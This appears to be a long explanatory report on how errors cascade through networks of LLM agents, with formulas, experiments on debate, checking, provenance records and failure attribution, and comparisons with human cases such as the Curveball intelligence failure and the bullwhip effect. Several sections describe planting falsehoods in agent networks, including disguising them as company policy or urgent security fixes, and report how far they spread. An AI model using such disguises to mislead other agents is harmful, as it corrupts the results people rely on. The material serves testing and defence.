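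Little of this bias came from one agent persuading another. In the experiment with GPT-4.1-mini, over 86% of it was already present in the first answers, and the number of biased agents fell during the conversation. Agents that represented a group often considered the question only from that group's side, while a single agent usually weighed several viewpoints. Having agents answer alone first would not have prevented this, but giving them neutral roles helped far more. All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier.

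Qian's own experiment used newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Committees of two or three agents discussed 50 questions of political and social opinion. Each agent first chose an answer alone, then replied to the others under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The instructions strongly affected what the agents said. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, depending on the committee, and in 10% to 19% of hostile ones. But the instructions had almost no effect on the agents' final choices, which matched their first choices in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

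The agents may have held firm because they resisted weak arguments or because they ignored good ones. The questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't distinguish the two or show whether debate between current models raises accuracy. But it does suggest that an orchestrator shouldn't judge whether agents agree by the tone of their debate, since they can sound friendly and unanimous while still holding different answers.

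### How many rounds to allow

The number of rounds should depend partly on the number of links in the network, because a message travels one link per round. If ten agents sit in a ring and each hears two neighbours, an agent's evidence takes five rounds to reach the agent opposite. If all ten hear each other, it takes one round. The ring also uses slightly more messages, with 20 in each of five rounds for a total of 100, compared with 90 in the fully connected group.

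Once all the agents have seen each other's evidence, further rounds help only if agents collect new evidence or find mistakes in each other's reasoning. Otherwise, they mostly increase the risk of double counting. Kenton and colleagues found no significant benefit from additional turns of debate.

Stopping when the agents say they agree is a poor rule, because Qian's instructions strongly affected reported agreement. Stopping when their answers stop changing is better, but a group can also settle on a wrong answer. A designer with test questions can record every agent's answer before the discussion and after each round, then calculate how accurate a vote would be at each point. If accuracy peaks after one round and confidence keeps rising after that, one round is enough. If accuracy is highest before the discussion, the network should skip the discussion and vote on the initial answers.

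## Placing checks and testing the network with planted errors

The network's layout limits how many agents an error can reach in each round, but the agents also have to drop the error faster than they pass it on. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how fast they must drop it.

### How much repair a network needs

Their model follows one false claim through several rounds of messages. The spread rate is the chance that a message from an agent holding the claim leads a given listener to adopt it. The repair rate is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round. While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if:

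spread rate × largest eigenvalue of the who-hears-whom matrix > repair rate

The matrix is a table with a 1 wherever one agent hears another and a 0 everywhere else. If every agent forwards each copy of a message to everyone who hears it, the matrix's largest eigenvalue is the factor by which the number of copies grows per round in the long run. If six agents all hear each other, one message becomes 5 copies, then 25, so the eigenvalue is 5. If one of the six is a hub and the others exchange messages only with it, the hub's message becomes 5 copies, all 5 come back to the hub, and the hub sends out 25. The copies multiply by 5 every two rounds, so the eigenvalue is √5, or about 2.24.

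With a spread rate of 0.1, six agents need the following repair rates:

| Layout | Largest eigenvalue | Error dies out if repair rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| All hear each other | 5 | 0.50 |
| Hub with five two-way links | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| Ring, each hears two neighbours | 2 | 0.20 |
| One-way chain | 0 | no answer |

In the fully connected group, the error dies out only if each agent holding it has a more than 50% chance of dropping it in each round. If this repair rate is only 0.2, the share of agents holding the error in the model settles at about 55%. Checks that block false messages lower the spread rate instead. At a repair rate of 0.2, they would have to stop 60% of false messages to eliminate the error in the fully connected group, but only about 11% in the hub network.

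In a one-way chain, messages never return to earlier agents, so the eigenvalue is 0 and the formula never predicts spread, however readily the agents believe each other. An error can still reach every agent in the chain. The formula predicts only whether an error can persist by returning to agents that have dropped it, so for a chain the designer has to calculate the error hop by hop.

### What the planted falsehoods showed

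To estimate the two rates, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in groups of five agents and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds.

| Layout | Spread rate | Repair rate | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| All hear each other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

For the fully connected group, the left side of the formula is 0.37 × 4, or 1.48, about sixty times the repair rate. But a codeword is neither true nor false, so the agents had no reason to drop it, and these repair rates are weak evidence of how well agents correct mistakes. The model fit the observed curves closely, but it had two adjustable rates and only four data points per layout. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic, not a guarantee for deployed systems.

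They also planted a falsehood, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's instructions. They tested this in six widely used frameworks for building agent networks. The notice reached every agent in five of them and 89% of agents in the sixth, even in networks with a reviewer. The later agents apparently had no information that contradicted the notice, so the reviewers could judge only whether it sounded reasonable.

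How far a planted falsehood spread depended heavily on where it started. In two hub networks, a falsehood planted at the hub reached all the agents, while one planted at a worker reached 9.7% of them in one network and 15.9% in the other.

The way a false claim was presented also affected whether it survived into the final result. In most set-ups, a bare claim almost never did. When the message described the same kind of claim as company policy, it survived in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth.

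Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. They report that a correction at step 2 came after 1.0 "polluted rounds" and one at step 6 after 3.9. This measure counts the erroneous text agents produced before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if late corrections worked perfectly.

### A layer that traces each claim's ancestry

As a defence, the researchers put a program between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and keeps a graph of where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it. The program passes on a claim that follows from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts confirmed ones, the program returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.

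The program's three modes differ in how they treat claims that are neither confirmed nor contradicted. "Speed" passes them on with a warning label, "Balanced" verifies those from influential agents, and "Strict" verifies them all. The table compares these modes with agents that only review their own work. The first column averages the results of two attacks, one that disguised the falsehood as company policy and one that disguised it as an urgent security fix. The cost averages also include attacks with undisguised falsehoods.

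| Defence | Usable results without the error | Tokens per such result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 6% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Speed | 84% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Balanced | 89% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Strict | 91% | 57,600 | 218 |

Speed, the mode that used the fewest tokens, produced most of the gain. Strict used nearly three times as many tokens for seven more points. Two rival guards also kept the error out of many final results, but mostly by halting the work. They produced usable, error-free results in only 1% to 2% of runs, which a count of infections alone would not have shown.

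Finding errors barely helped unless the program also stopped them. With detection on but blocking and rewriting off, the final result avoided the error in 3% of runs, compared with 2% without any defence, and the network used almost five times as many tokens.

These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because the program verified claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built. In the worst pairing, Speed kept the error out of only 58% of results. The defence also didn't bring the networks below the threshold. In one hub network, Speed cut the fitted spread rate from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of agents the error reached from 80% to 18%. But the fitted repair rate was zero, so according to the formula the error was still spreading slowly when the run ended, and it might have reached more agents in a longer run.

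### Where to put a check

The formula also gives the effect of a single check. Suppose a check removes 80% of the false messages one agent sends. If that agent is the hub in the six-agent example, the repair rate the network needs falls from 0.22 to 0.10. In the fully connected group, the same check on one agent lowers it only from 0.50 to 0.42, because the other agents still pass the error to each other.

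In a hub network, therefore, the first place to check is the hub's outgoing messages. In a chain, the best place is early, before a writer turns figures into prose, as Singh and Pawar's experiment showed. Any network also needs a check just before an action it can't undo, such as a payment. But adding checks doesn't always help, because false alarms block correct messages.

### What the checker has to see

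A checker that reads only the report can find contradictions and implausible figures, but it has to read the supplier's contract to find out whether the price is fixed for two years or three.

It also has to make different mistakes from the agent it checks. Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions, and an equally accurate checker answers them again from the same evidence and objects when it disagrees. Then:

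share of errors caught = checker's accuracy × (1 − correlation of their errors)

If an agent and its checker are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the checker catches 70% of the agent's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it catches 35%. At 0.719, the correlation Bara found for repeated numerical readings of one memo, it would catch only 20%.

When two equally accurate agents disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so half of this checker's objections are false alarms, whatever the correlation. An objection is therefore a reason to go back to the contract, but not to reverse the answer. A better checker has something the first agent lacked, such as another document, a calculation it can run, or a program that compares the figure with the original.

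### Records and messages that let others check

A provenance record shows where a claim came from and which agents altered it. The record for the contract figure would list the contract and clause it came from, the agent and model that read it, every agent that changed it, and any check it has passed.

With such a record, an orchestrator can recognise a report that rests entirely on reports it already has. That report should not change the orchestrator's belief unless the agent that wrote it added information from its training. Bara points out that even a model told only to paraphrase may add such information, which is one reason to record the model as well as the document.

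Two agents with separate sources in the record may still not be independent, because their datasets may sample the same population or their documents may rely on a third that neither mentions. An agent that gains influence by appearing independent also has a reason to hide its sources, so the program that delivers the messages should write the record. That program can log what each agent received.

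Agents can help by passing on evidence instead of conclusions. A summary can't contain more information about a question than its source did, except for what the summarising agent already knew. So the search agent should send the clause, its interpretation and its confidence in that interpretation. A later agent should keep what it received separate from what it added. Suppose agent A reports evidence worth 0.85 in log-odds, and agent B adds 0.85 from an invoice. If B sends only the total of 1.69, a third agent that has also heard from A may add the two messages and get 2.54, a probability of 93%. If B lists the two parts, the third agent can count A's evidence once and get 1.69, or 84%.

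### A cautious rule for unknown overlap

Sometimes the record is missing and an orchestrator can't tell how far two estimates overlap. Julier and Uhlmann's method, covariance intersection, is made for this case. For a single quantity with error variances V₁ and V₂:

1 / combined variance = w / V₁ + (1 − w) / V₂

The orchestrator chooses w between 0 and 1 to minimize the combined variance. Because the two weights add up to 1, it never counts shared evidence twice. For a single number, the minimum comes from using the more accurate estimate and ignoring the other. If two estimates are each typically off by 100 dollars, the stated error stays at 100 dollars, while assuming independence would give 71 dollars.

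The method is more useful when agents are good at different things. Suppose one agent is typically off by 100 dollars on a repair's cost and 4 days on its length, and another by 400 dollars and 1 day. If each agent's cost and length errors are uncorrelated, w = 0.5 gives a combined estimate with stated errors of about 137 dollars and 1.4 days. The true errors will be no larger than this on average, however strongly the two agents' errors are correlated, as long as the agents described their errors correctly.

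For yes-or-no claims, the corresponding rule is to average the agents' log-odds instead of adding them. If five agents are each 70% confident, the orchestrator is then also 70% confident. If their evidence was independent, this wastes most of it, since 98.6% confidence would have been justified. Bara therefore recommends the cautious rule only when the dependence is unknown, and full addition or a correlation formula when it is known. Partial records also help, because a newer version of covariance intersection can use whatever overlap is known.

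### Withdrawing a claim that has spread

Sending a correction is often not enough. Suppose all six agents in the fully connected group hold an error and one of them drops it. At a spread rate of 0.1, the other five have a 41% chance of persuading that agent again in the next round (1 − 0.9⁵). The network needs to block the old claim in every message while it corrects the agents, or correct them all at once.

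It also has to find the conclusions that depend on the claim. The five-year budget may depend on it without mentioning a fixed price, so a text search could miss the budget. With a provenance record, a program can list everything derived from the claim, remove the claim, and rerun each affected step from the last message that did not depend on it. If agents recorded how much each piece of evidence changed their beliefs, they can subtract the claim's effect. Neither method reverses a payment already sent, which needs a separate remedy.

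### Auditing the reasoning instead of counting votes

A majority vote takes no account of why the agents disagree. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tested an auditor model that examines the reasons for disagreement. A program splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree. Wherever the tree branches, the auditor receives the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch.

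Averaged across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, auditing was right 59.5% of the time and majority voting 56.3%. A judge model that read the agents' answers in full did no better than voting, at 55.8%. When the majority was wrong but a minority had the right answer, the auditor chose the right answer in 65% of cases on one set of mathematics problems and 82% on another, while majority voting is wrong in all such cases by definition.

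Auditing beat voting here by about three points. The agents were small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the step where a mathematical argument goes wrong is easier to check than a disputed reading of a contract. Models also tend to favour the branch that more agents took. To correct this bias in the auditor, Yang and colleagues trained it on examples with known answers in which the size of the majority did not indicate which branch was right.

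### False information among honest agents

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) planted false passages in debates between three honest agents. This group is separate from Becker, Brackbill and Centola, who studied people. They compared each debate with three copies of the same model that answered separately and then voted. The same number of copies read the false passage as in the debate.

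Debate looked robust with one misinformed agent because the two well-informed agents outnumbered the third. It was never significantly better than the separate vote in that case, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. When two or three agents were misinformed, debate did better than the vote by up to 24 points, although one of the three models, Llama 3.3, gained on fewer tasks.

The misinformed agents were no more persuasive than any other agent that disagreed. They spread their answer because they disagreed more often, and speaking last helped them. Other agents adopted their answer in 24% to 62% of cases when the misinformed agents spoke last and in at most 17% when they spoke first. If the last speaker decides for the group, the designer should vary who speaks last or have the agents vote instead.

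Becker and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed 2% to 25% of final answers but never raised accuracy, probably because the agents had already settled on their answers. The second, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable, worked better. When all three agents had the false passage, the warning raised accuracy under voting by up to 18 points. When the passage was true, it caused no detectable loss of accuracy, though the tests were small enough to miss a loss of a few points. Two judge models had picked out the false passages as clearly misleading, so typical false information would do less harm.

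### A test protocol

A designer can apply the same kind of comparison to a whole network:

1. Collect questions with known answers. For each, write a plausible error of a kind the agents really make, and a true message of the same length, style and claimed source.
2. Run the network without either message, several times, to see how much its answers vary by themselves.
3. Plant the error at one position and run the network again with the same questions, models and prompts. Repeat this for every position, including the hub and the last speaker. Leave no label or formatting that gives the planted message away.
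4. In half of these runs, give another agent evidence that refutes the error. Without such runs, the test measures only how errors travel and not whether the network corrects them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the true message, giving the other agent misleading evidence where it previously had the refutation.
6. Run the same agents with the same messages but no exchange, and take a vote. This shows whether any protection comes from discussion or only from numbers.

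Three measurements describe what happened to the planted claim. Its reach is the share of agents that rely on it at the end, minus the same share in the run where it wasn't planted. Its growth is the number of agents relying on it after a round divided by the number before, or the gain per hop if the error is numerical. The third is the network's final confidence in the claim, compared with what the evidence supports.

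Agents can rely on a claim without repeating it, so searching for its wording will underestimate how far it spreads. A better method is to change the planted figure from three years to four and see whether the final budget changes.

The results for the true message matter as much as those for the error, because a network that ignores every message would pass a test that used only errors. Suppose a network is right 80% of the time without a planted message, 62% with an error planted at the hub, and 86% with a true message there. The error lowers accuracy by 18 points and the true message raises it by 6, so messages at that position improve accuracy only if fewer than 6/(6 + 18), or 25%, of them are wrong. A new check should raise this limit, and the designer can test this by measuring the limit with the check on and off.

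Detecting rare failures takes many runs. If the planted error spreads in none of 20 runs, the true rate of spread could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 300 such runs, the upper limit is 1%.

### Finding the responsible agent after a failure

The designer of a test with planted errors knows where each error entered, but after a real failure someone has to find out. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failure logs from 127 networks and had three experts find the decisive error in each, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The experts needed 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements.

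GPT-4o did much worse. Its best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. A different method was best at naming the exact step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, hardly better than the 11.6% for guessing. In logs of more than about 90 steps, its accuracy on steps fell to nearly zero. The methods did better in aggregate, and all of them correctly identified which agent caused the most failures in one widely used network. Such tools may therefore show a designer which agent to improve, even if they can't yet explain a particular failure.

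Newer models have improved on this only slightly. In *ReCast* (2026), three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, went through logs step by step and found the responsible step in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the set of logs. The difficulty seems to come from the networks themselves. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent logs out of its tests because models already solve nearly all of them.

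Some failures have no single responsible agent. If four of five agents vote for the wrong answer without seeing each other's work, correcting any one of them still leaves a three-to-two majority for that answer. By the definition above, none of the four made a decisive error, even though together they caused the failure. Agents that share a bias will often fail this way. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, accordingly distinguishes failures with one cause, failures that pass along a chain, and failures with several causes.

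Replaying the run is more reliable than reading the log. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has an agent redo one step many times and measures how often the network then fails. Redoing an early step also means redoing every later one, and changes in those later steps can make a harmless early step look like the cause. To avoid this, a designer can compare these replays with others that keep the original step and redo only what came after it. If the network fails in 90% of runs with the original step and 30% with a new one, the step probably mattered. The method can also divide responsibility among steps that cause a failure only in combination. So far, the evidence for the method comes from artificial cases with known causes. Logs from a planted-error test would provide more realistic cases where the cause is still known, because the designer knows exactly which message was false.

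## Comparing agent networks with error cascades in human organisations

People in organisations also rely on reports that they can't check, and investigators have reconstructed some of the resulting failures almost message by message. Three of the best-documented cases come from intelligence agencies, medical research and supply chains. They show how errors grew and what people did about them, but not how often such failures happen, because chains of reports that turn out to be right don't get investigated.

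### US intelligence on Iraqi weapons

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies jointly reported with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Inspectors who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had destroyed them about a decade earlier. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, investigated the mistake. Its *Case Study* (2005) attributes the mistake mainly to one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories.

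A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and refused to give US officials direct access to him. It passed its notes to a Defense Department agency, which sent out almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. As these reports accumulated, the agencies' language became more certain:

| Date | What the agencies told policymakers |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | A single credible source suggests that Iraq has produced biological agents, but the agencies can't confirm it |
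| October 2001 | Iraq continues to produce at least three agents |
| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq can make agents in mobile units |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons |

Three other sources each provided one report on the mobile factories. One of them later recanted, and two intelligence services had already judged another to be a fabricator. The October estimate nevertheless attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources". A hundred reports that rest on one man's word count as only one independent report, but policymakers had no way to see this.

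Nobody took responsibility for checking Curveball. The Defense Department agency considered itself a conduit and left the checking to the analysts who read its reports. The analysts could judge only whether his story was technically plausible, so they called him "credible" if it was. Readers outside the agencies would take that to mean he was reliable. In autumn 2002, a CIA division chief heard from the foreign service that Curveball might be a fabricator. He passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed his colleagues had other evidence.

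The commissioners call it "layering" when analysts build one judgement on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. For example, the estimate stated that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile in the past year. This claim relied on a judgement that trucks in satellite images were moving chemical weapons, which relied on a judgement about what one type of tanker truck was for. A review after the war found that the activity in the images had nothing to do with chemical weapons. Satellites had also more than doubled their coverage of suspected sites from 2001 to 2002. Analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown, so they mistook some of the extra images for extra activity.

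Layering judgments on one another can make a weak conclusion look strong, even if every step is reasonable. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines "likely" for US intelligence analysts as a probability between 55% and 80%. Suppose a conclusion depends on three steps, each likely if the previous one is correct, and nothing else supports it. Its probability is between 17% and 51%. An analyst who calls the conclusion "likely" has ignored the doubts about the first two steps.

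Reports about one kind of weapon also removed analysts' doubts about another. One senior analyst told the commission that the chemical weapons team had been starting to think Iraq didn't have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports about biological weapons changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Someone who read the two assessments side by side could easily have thought that each supported the other.

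Contrary evidence had little effect because analysts attributed it to Iraqi deception. Images of one site showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trucks used, and analysts speculated that the wall was temporary and meant to fool them. They treated failed searches as a sign that the factories were well hidden. Suppose a search would find the factories half the time if they existed. A failed search should then halve the odds that they exist, taking an analyst from 85% confidence to 74%. A second independent failure should lower that to 59%, but an analyst who attributes both failures to good hiding stays at 85%.

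Bad information was also hard to withdraw. The Defense Department agency announced in May 2002 that one of the supporting sources was a fabricator, but did not recall his report. Analysts started using the report again in July, and it contributed to the October estimate and to Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations the following February.

The commissioners found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Cirincione (2005) argues that their report contains evidence against this conclusion, because two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" after questioning Curveball's reliability. However, the failure can be explained without political pressure. Most of the analysts had the same history in mind, including Iraq's success in hiding a nuclear programme before 1991, and they were reading the same reports.

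### What the intelligence agencies changed

ODNI's directive addresses most of these faults. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider other explanations. They must also explain any change from earlier judgements, which would have drawn attention to the move from "suggests" to "has".

It is harder to show that these rules work. The National Intelligence University reports that the earlier, 2007 version of the directive required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels. Analysts and agencies then used the terms inconsistently. A label such as "high confidence" can pass through every hop unchanged and still mean something different to each reader.

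Caveats also have to be in the part of a report that people read. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, acknowledged in remarks broadcast by PBS that the summary at the front of the October estimate had too few caveats. The full text explained the doubts and dissents much better, but not everyone had read it. The problem was worse in the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the president receives each morning. The WMD Commission found that these articles often gave no sign of the uncertainty behind their judgements.

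The commissioners also encouraged the use of "red teams", groups whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. They considered this insufficient because a red team usually tests a finished judgement. They thought analysts also need to test other explanations against each piece of evidence as it arrives.

### A medical claim that spread through citations

Scientific papers cite their sources, which should make common origins easier to find. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed one claim through 242 papers and 675 citations. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, damages muscle fibres in people with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis, and that the fibres produce the protein themselves.

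Ten of the papers contained the experimental data that mattered most. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 and at most five in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to the ten, about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each.

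Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones, so the laboratory's prestige alone does not explain which papers scientists cited. The laboratory's own members never cited one of the two again. Greenberg suggests that a negative result gives its authors little more to write about, while a positive one leads to further papers that repeat it.

Review articles then multiplied the support. Greenberg counted citation paths, or unbroken chains of citations from one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, but supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. There were only 28 critical paths. Four reviews by one research group, none containing new data, lay on 95% of all paths.

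The number of paths grows this fast because each new paper can reach the original through every paper it cites. In a line of ten papers that each cite all the earlier ones, the tenth has 256 paths to the first. The tenth naive agent in Eyster and Rabin's model counts the first agent's evidence the same number of times. The figure of 220,553 counts the apparently separate routes that led back to four papers from one laboratory. It doesn't measure how strongly anyone believed the claim, because scientists don't count paths.

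Some papers also misreported the work they cited. Papers from the supportive laboratory had hypothesised that beta amyloid appears before the muscle shows other damage, but later papers cited them and stated this as fact. Nine of the 37 citations for this claim were to papers that did not discuss it. Three papers also cited a study as confirmation, although three of its five patients had none of the protein. Ten years later, those three citations were part of 7,848 supportive paths.

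Greenberg tested the effect of selective citation by simulating a network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became "authorities" under a method that search engines use to rank web pages. This is good evidence that selective citation gave the supportive papers their prominence, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. The result also depends on Greenberg's reading of each statement, and a second investigator checked only 17% of the papers.

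*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in research on surgery to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs. Among 51 follow-up studies, supporters of the operation cited each other heavily, while a paper that questioned its effectiveness received only two citations.

Both analyses examined claims that someone already doubted, so they don't show how often ordinary citations fail. *MyCites* cites a check of 306 ecology citations, which found that 7.2% did not support the claim at all. If each hop in a chain of citations failed at this rate, independently and without correction, only 69% of claims would survive five hops. Authors who read the original data can make far fewer errors.

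### Five sentences about opioid addiction

A misleading claim can come from an accurate source. In 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick about addiction among hospital patients. According to a later *BMJ* editorial by Becker, the letter covered 39,946 patients, about a third of whom had received opioids. Porter and Jick reported four well-documented cases of addiction among the opioid recipients with no history of addiction.

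In 2017, Pamela Leung, David Juurlink and colleagues found 608 citations of the letter. The news site Inverse reports that 439 of the citing articles used it to support the safety of opioid prescriptions. Nearly 500 did not mention that the patients were in hospital, according to The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter*. Hospital staff had supervised these patients' treatment, so their low rate of addiction was weak evidence about the risk to people who take opioids at home for months.

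Leaving out those words made the letter relevant to a much larger market. Citations increased after OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, went on sale in 1995. Leung and colleagues believe the pattern of citation contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction. Counting citations can't establish how many prescriptions they led to, because doctors were also hearing from drug companies and colleagues.

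The journal eventually attached a warning to the letter. Readers who look up the original will see it, but those who find the claim in an article that cites the letter will not. Favourable citations had already become much less common by the time Leung and colleagues published, so the warning can't have caused that decline. In WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets*, Jick expressed regret at how others had used the letter.

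This is a harder problem for agents than a false source. A program that checks only whether a cited document exists, or whether the number in a summary matches it, would approve most of these citations. The provenance record also has to include the conditions under which the finding held, and the checker has to compare them with those of the new use.

### Orders that grow along a supply chain

Supply chains show most clearly how errors grow, because the messages are numbers. A shop orders from a wholesaler, which orders from a distributor, which orders from a factory. Each firm after the shop sees only the orders it receives and treats them as customer demand. But an order also includes the buyer's adjustments to its own stock, so the next firm reacts to those adjustments as if they were customer demand.

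Procter & Gamble noticed the result in its nappy sales. Babies used nappies at a steady rate, but orders from distributors varied a great deal. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang helped make this "bullwhip effect" well known in 1997.

Suppose a firm waits L weeks for deliveries, forecasts weekly demand by averaging the last p weeks, and keeps enough stock on hand or on order to cover the expected demand during the wait. Each week the newest figure enters the average and the oldest leaves it. The forecast changes by 1/p of the difference between them, and the stock target changes by L times as much. Therefore:

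order = newest demand + (L/p) × (newest demand − demand p weeks earlier)

If demand is independent from week to week, the variance of the orders is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of demand. Multiplied out:

variance of orders / variance of demand = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

In 2000, Frank Chen, Zvi Drezner, Jennifer Ryan and David Simchi-Levi proved that this is a lower bound for firms that use such a forecast. A firm that also adjusts its safety stock can amplify demand further. With L = 2 and p = 5, the bound is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12, so the variance more than doubles at each stage.

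Suppose weekly demand rises from 100 units to 110 and stays there. In the first week, the shop orders 110 + 0.4 × 10 = 114. The wholesaler sees a rise of 14 and orders 119.6, and the distributor orders 127.4. The factory then schedules 138.4, so a 10% rise in sales leads to a 38% rise in production.

Sharing actual customer demand would reduce this growth. The table gives the variance at each stage as a multiple of the variance of customer demand, with L = 2 and p = 5 throughout.

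| Stage | Each firm forecasts from the orders it receives | Each firm forecasts from customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 5.12 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | 13.5 | 6.28 |
| Factory | 37.7 | 9.32 |

Amplification over four stages is greater than 2.12 multiplied by itself for each stage, which gives 20.2, because the orders that reach the later firms aren't independent from week to week. A large order tends to precede a small one five weeks later, and the next firm's forecast reacts to the difference between the two. Some amplification remains in the last column because each firm still adjusts its stock. Halving the lead time or doubling the averaging window lowers the figure for one stage from 2.12 to 1.48, although a longer window also makes a firm slower to notice a real change.

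This is amplified noise, because orders still equal demand on average over the long run. An agent network could produce the same pattern if agents passed on requests for computing time or staff. The network could also produce a bias. If four agents in turn each add a 20% safety margin to a cost estimate, each treating the figure it receives as the bare cost, the final estimate is 2.07 times the original.

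People in experiments do worse than the formula requires. In 1989, John Sterman reported that players of the "beer game", a simulated four-stage supply chain, had average costs about ten times the lowest he could achieve with a simple ordering rule. Players often forgot about goods they had ordered but not yet received, so they ordered again for the same shortage. This is a kind of double counting, although the repeated information came from their own inventory.

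Real industries can limit the effect. In 2007, Gérard Cachon, Taylor Randall and Glen Schmidt examined US industry data and found amplification among wholesalers, but not among most retailers or manufacturers. Many firms smooth their production because large swings are expensive. A network of agents lacks this limit unless its designer penalises extreme messages.

### How people weigh what others report

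The cases don't show whether people generally believe each other too much. In 1997, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested this in a laboratory version of the cascade model. Students took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Two-thirds of the balls in one urn were light, and two-thirds in the other were dark. Before guessing, each student privately saw one ball and heard all the earlier guesses.

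Cascades formed in about 70% of the rounds where the draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. In theory, one cascade in five will be wrong if students go by their own ball whenever the evidence is tied. The students had no careers at stake and earned money for correct guesses, so sensible reasoning is enough to start a cascade.

Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of 13 such experiments found instead that people relied too heavily on their own evidence. When they would have done better to go against it and follow others, they failed to do so more than half the time. On average, they set aside their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

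They demanded an extra 0.69 in log-odds before they would follow. One ball in Anderson and Holt's game is worth the same amount, so such a person gives their own ball twice its proper weight. This costs the person money but helps those who come later, because they learn something new from a guess that reflects private evidence.

The language models in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic experiments made the opposite error and gave their own earlier beliefs too little weight. The tasks are too different to compare directly, because a student can see the ball but a model has to work out its own answer. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that advice for people will suit agents. Encouragement to listen more may help people but could lead an agent to abandon more of its correct answers.

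Researchers could test the difference by giving copies of a model private draws and showing them the earlier guesses. They would need to replace the urns with a new story, because many textbooks describe the original experiment and a model might just reproduce the expected behaviour.

People also double count shared information. In a 2019 study, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked participants to estimate a number from four computer-generated reports. In one version, the reports were independent. In another, participants saw the first estimate directly, and each of the other reports was the average of that estimate and a new one.

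For example, if the four underlying estimates are 1,400, 900, 1,000 and 1,100, their average is 1,100. The participant sees 1,400, 1,150, 1,200 and 1,250, which average 1,250. Taking the plain average gives the first estimate five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. To avoid this, the participant has to recover each hidden estimate by doubling the report and subtracting 1,400.

Many participants ignored the overlap entirely, while others corrected for it almost perfectly. Most had the arithmetic skills to make the correction, and drawing their attention to the underlying estimates greatly improved their answers. The strongest models in Shao and colleagues' test had a similar difficulty once the prompt no longer gave them exact correlations. In both experiments, the person or model had to work out how much the reports overlapped as well as know how to combine them.

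The hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, has been run on both people and language models. A 2012 review of 65 studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups whose members each held different facts were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members had all the facts. Anthropic's groups of agents mostly showed the same weakness.

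### What agent networks share with these cases

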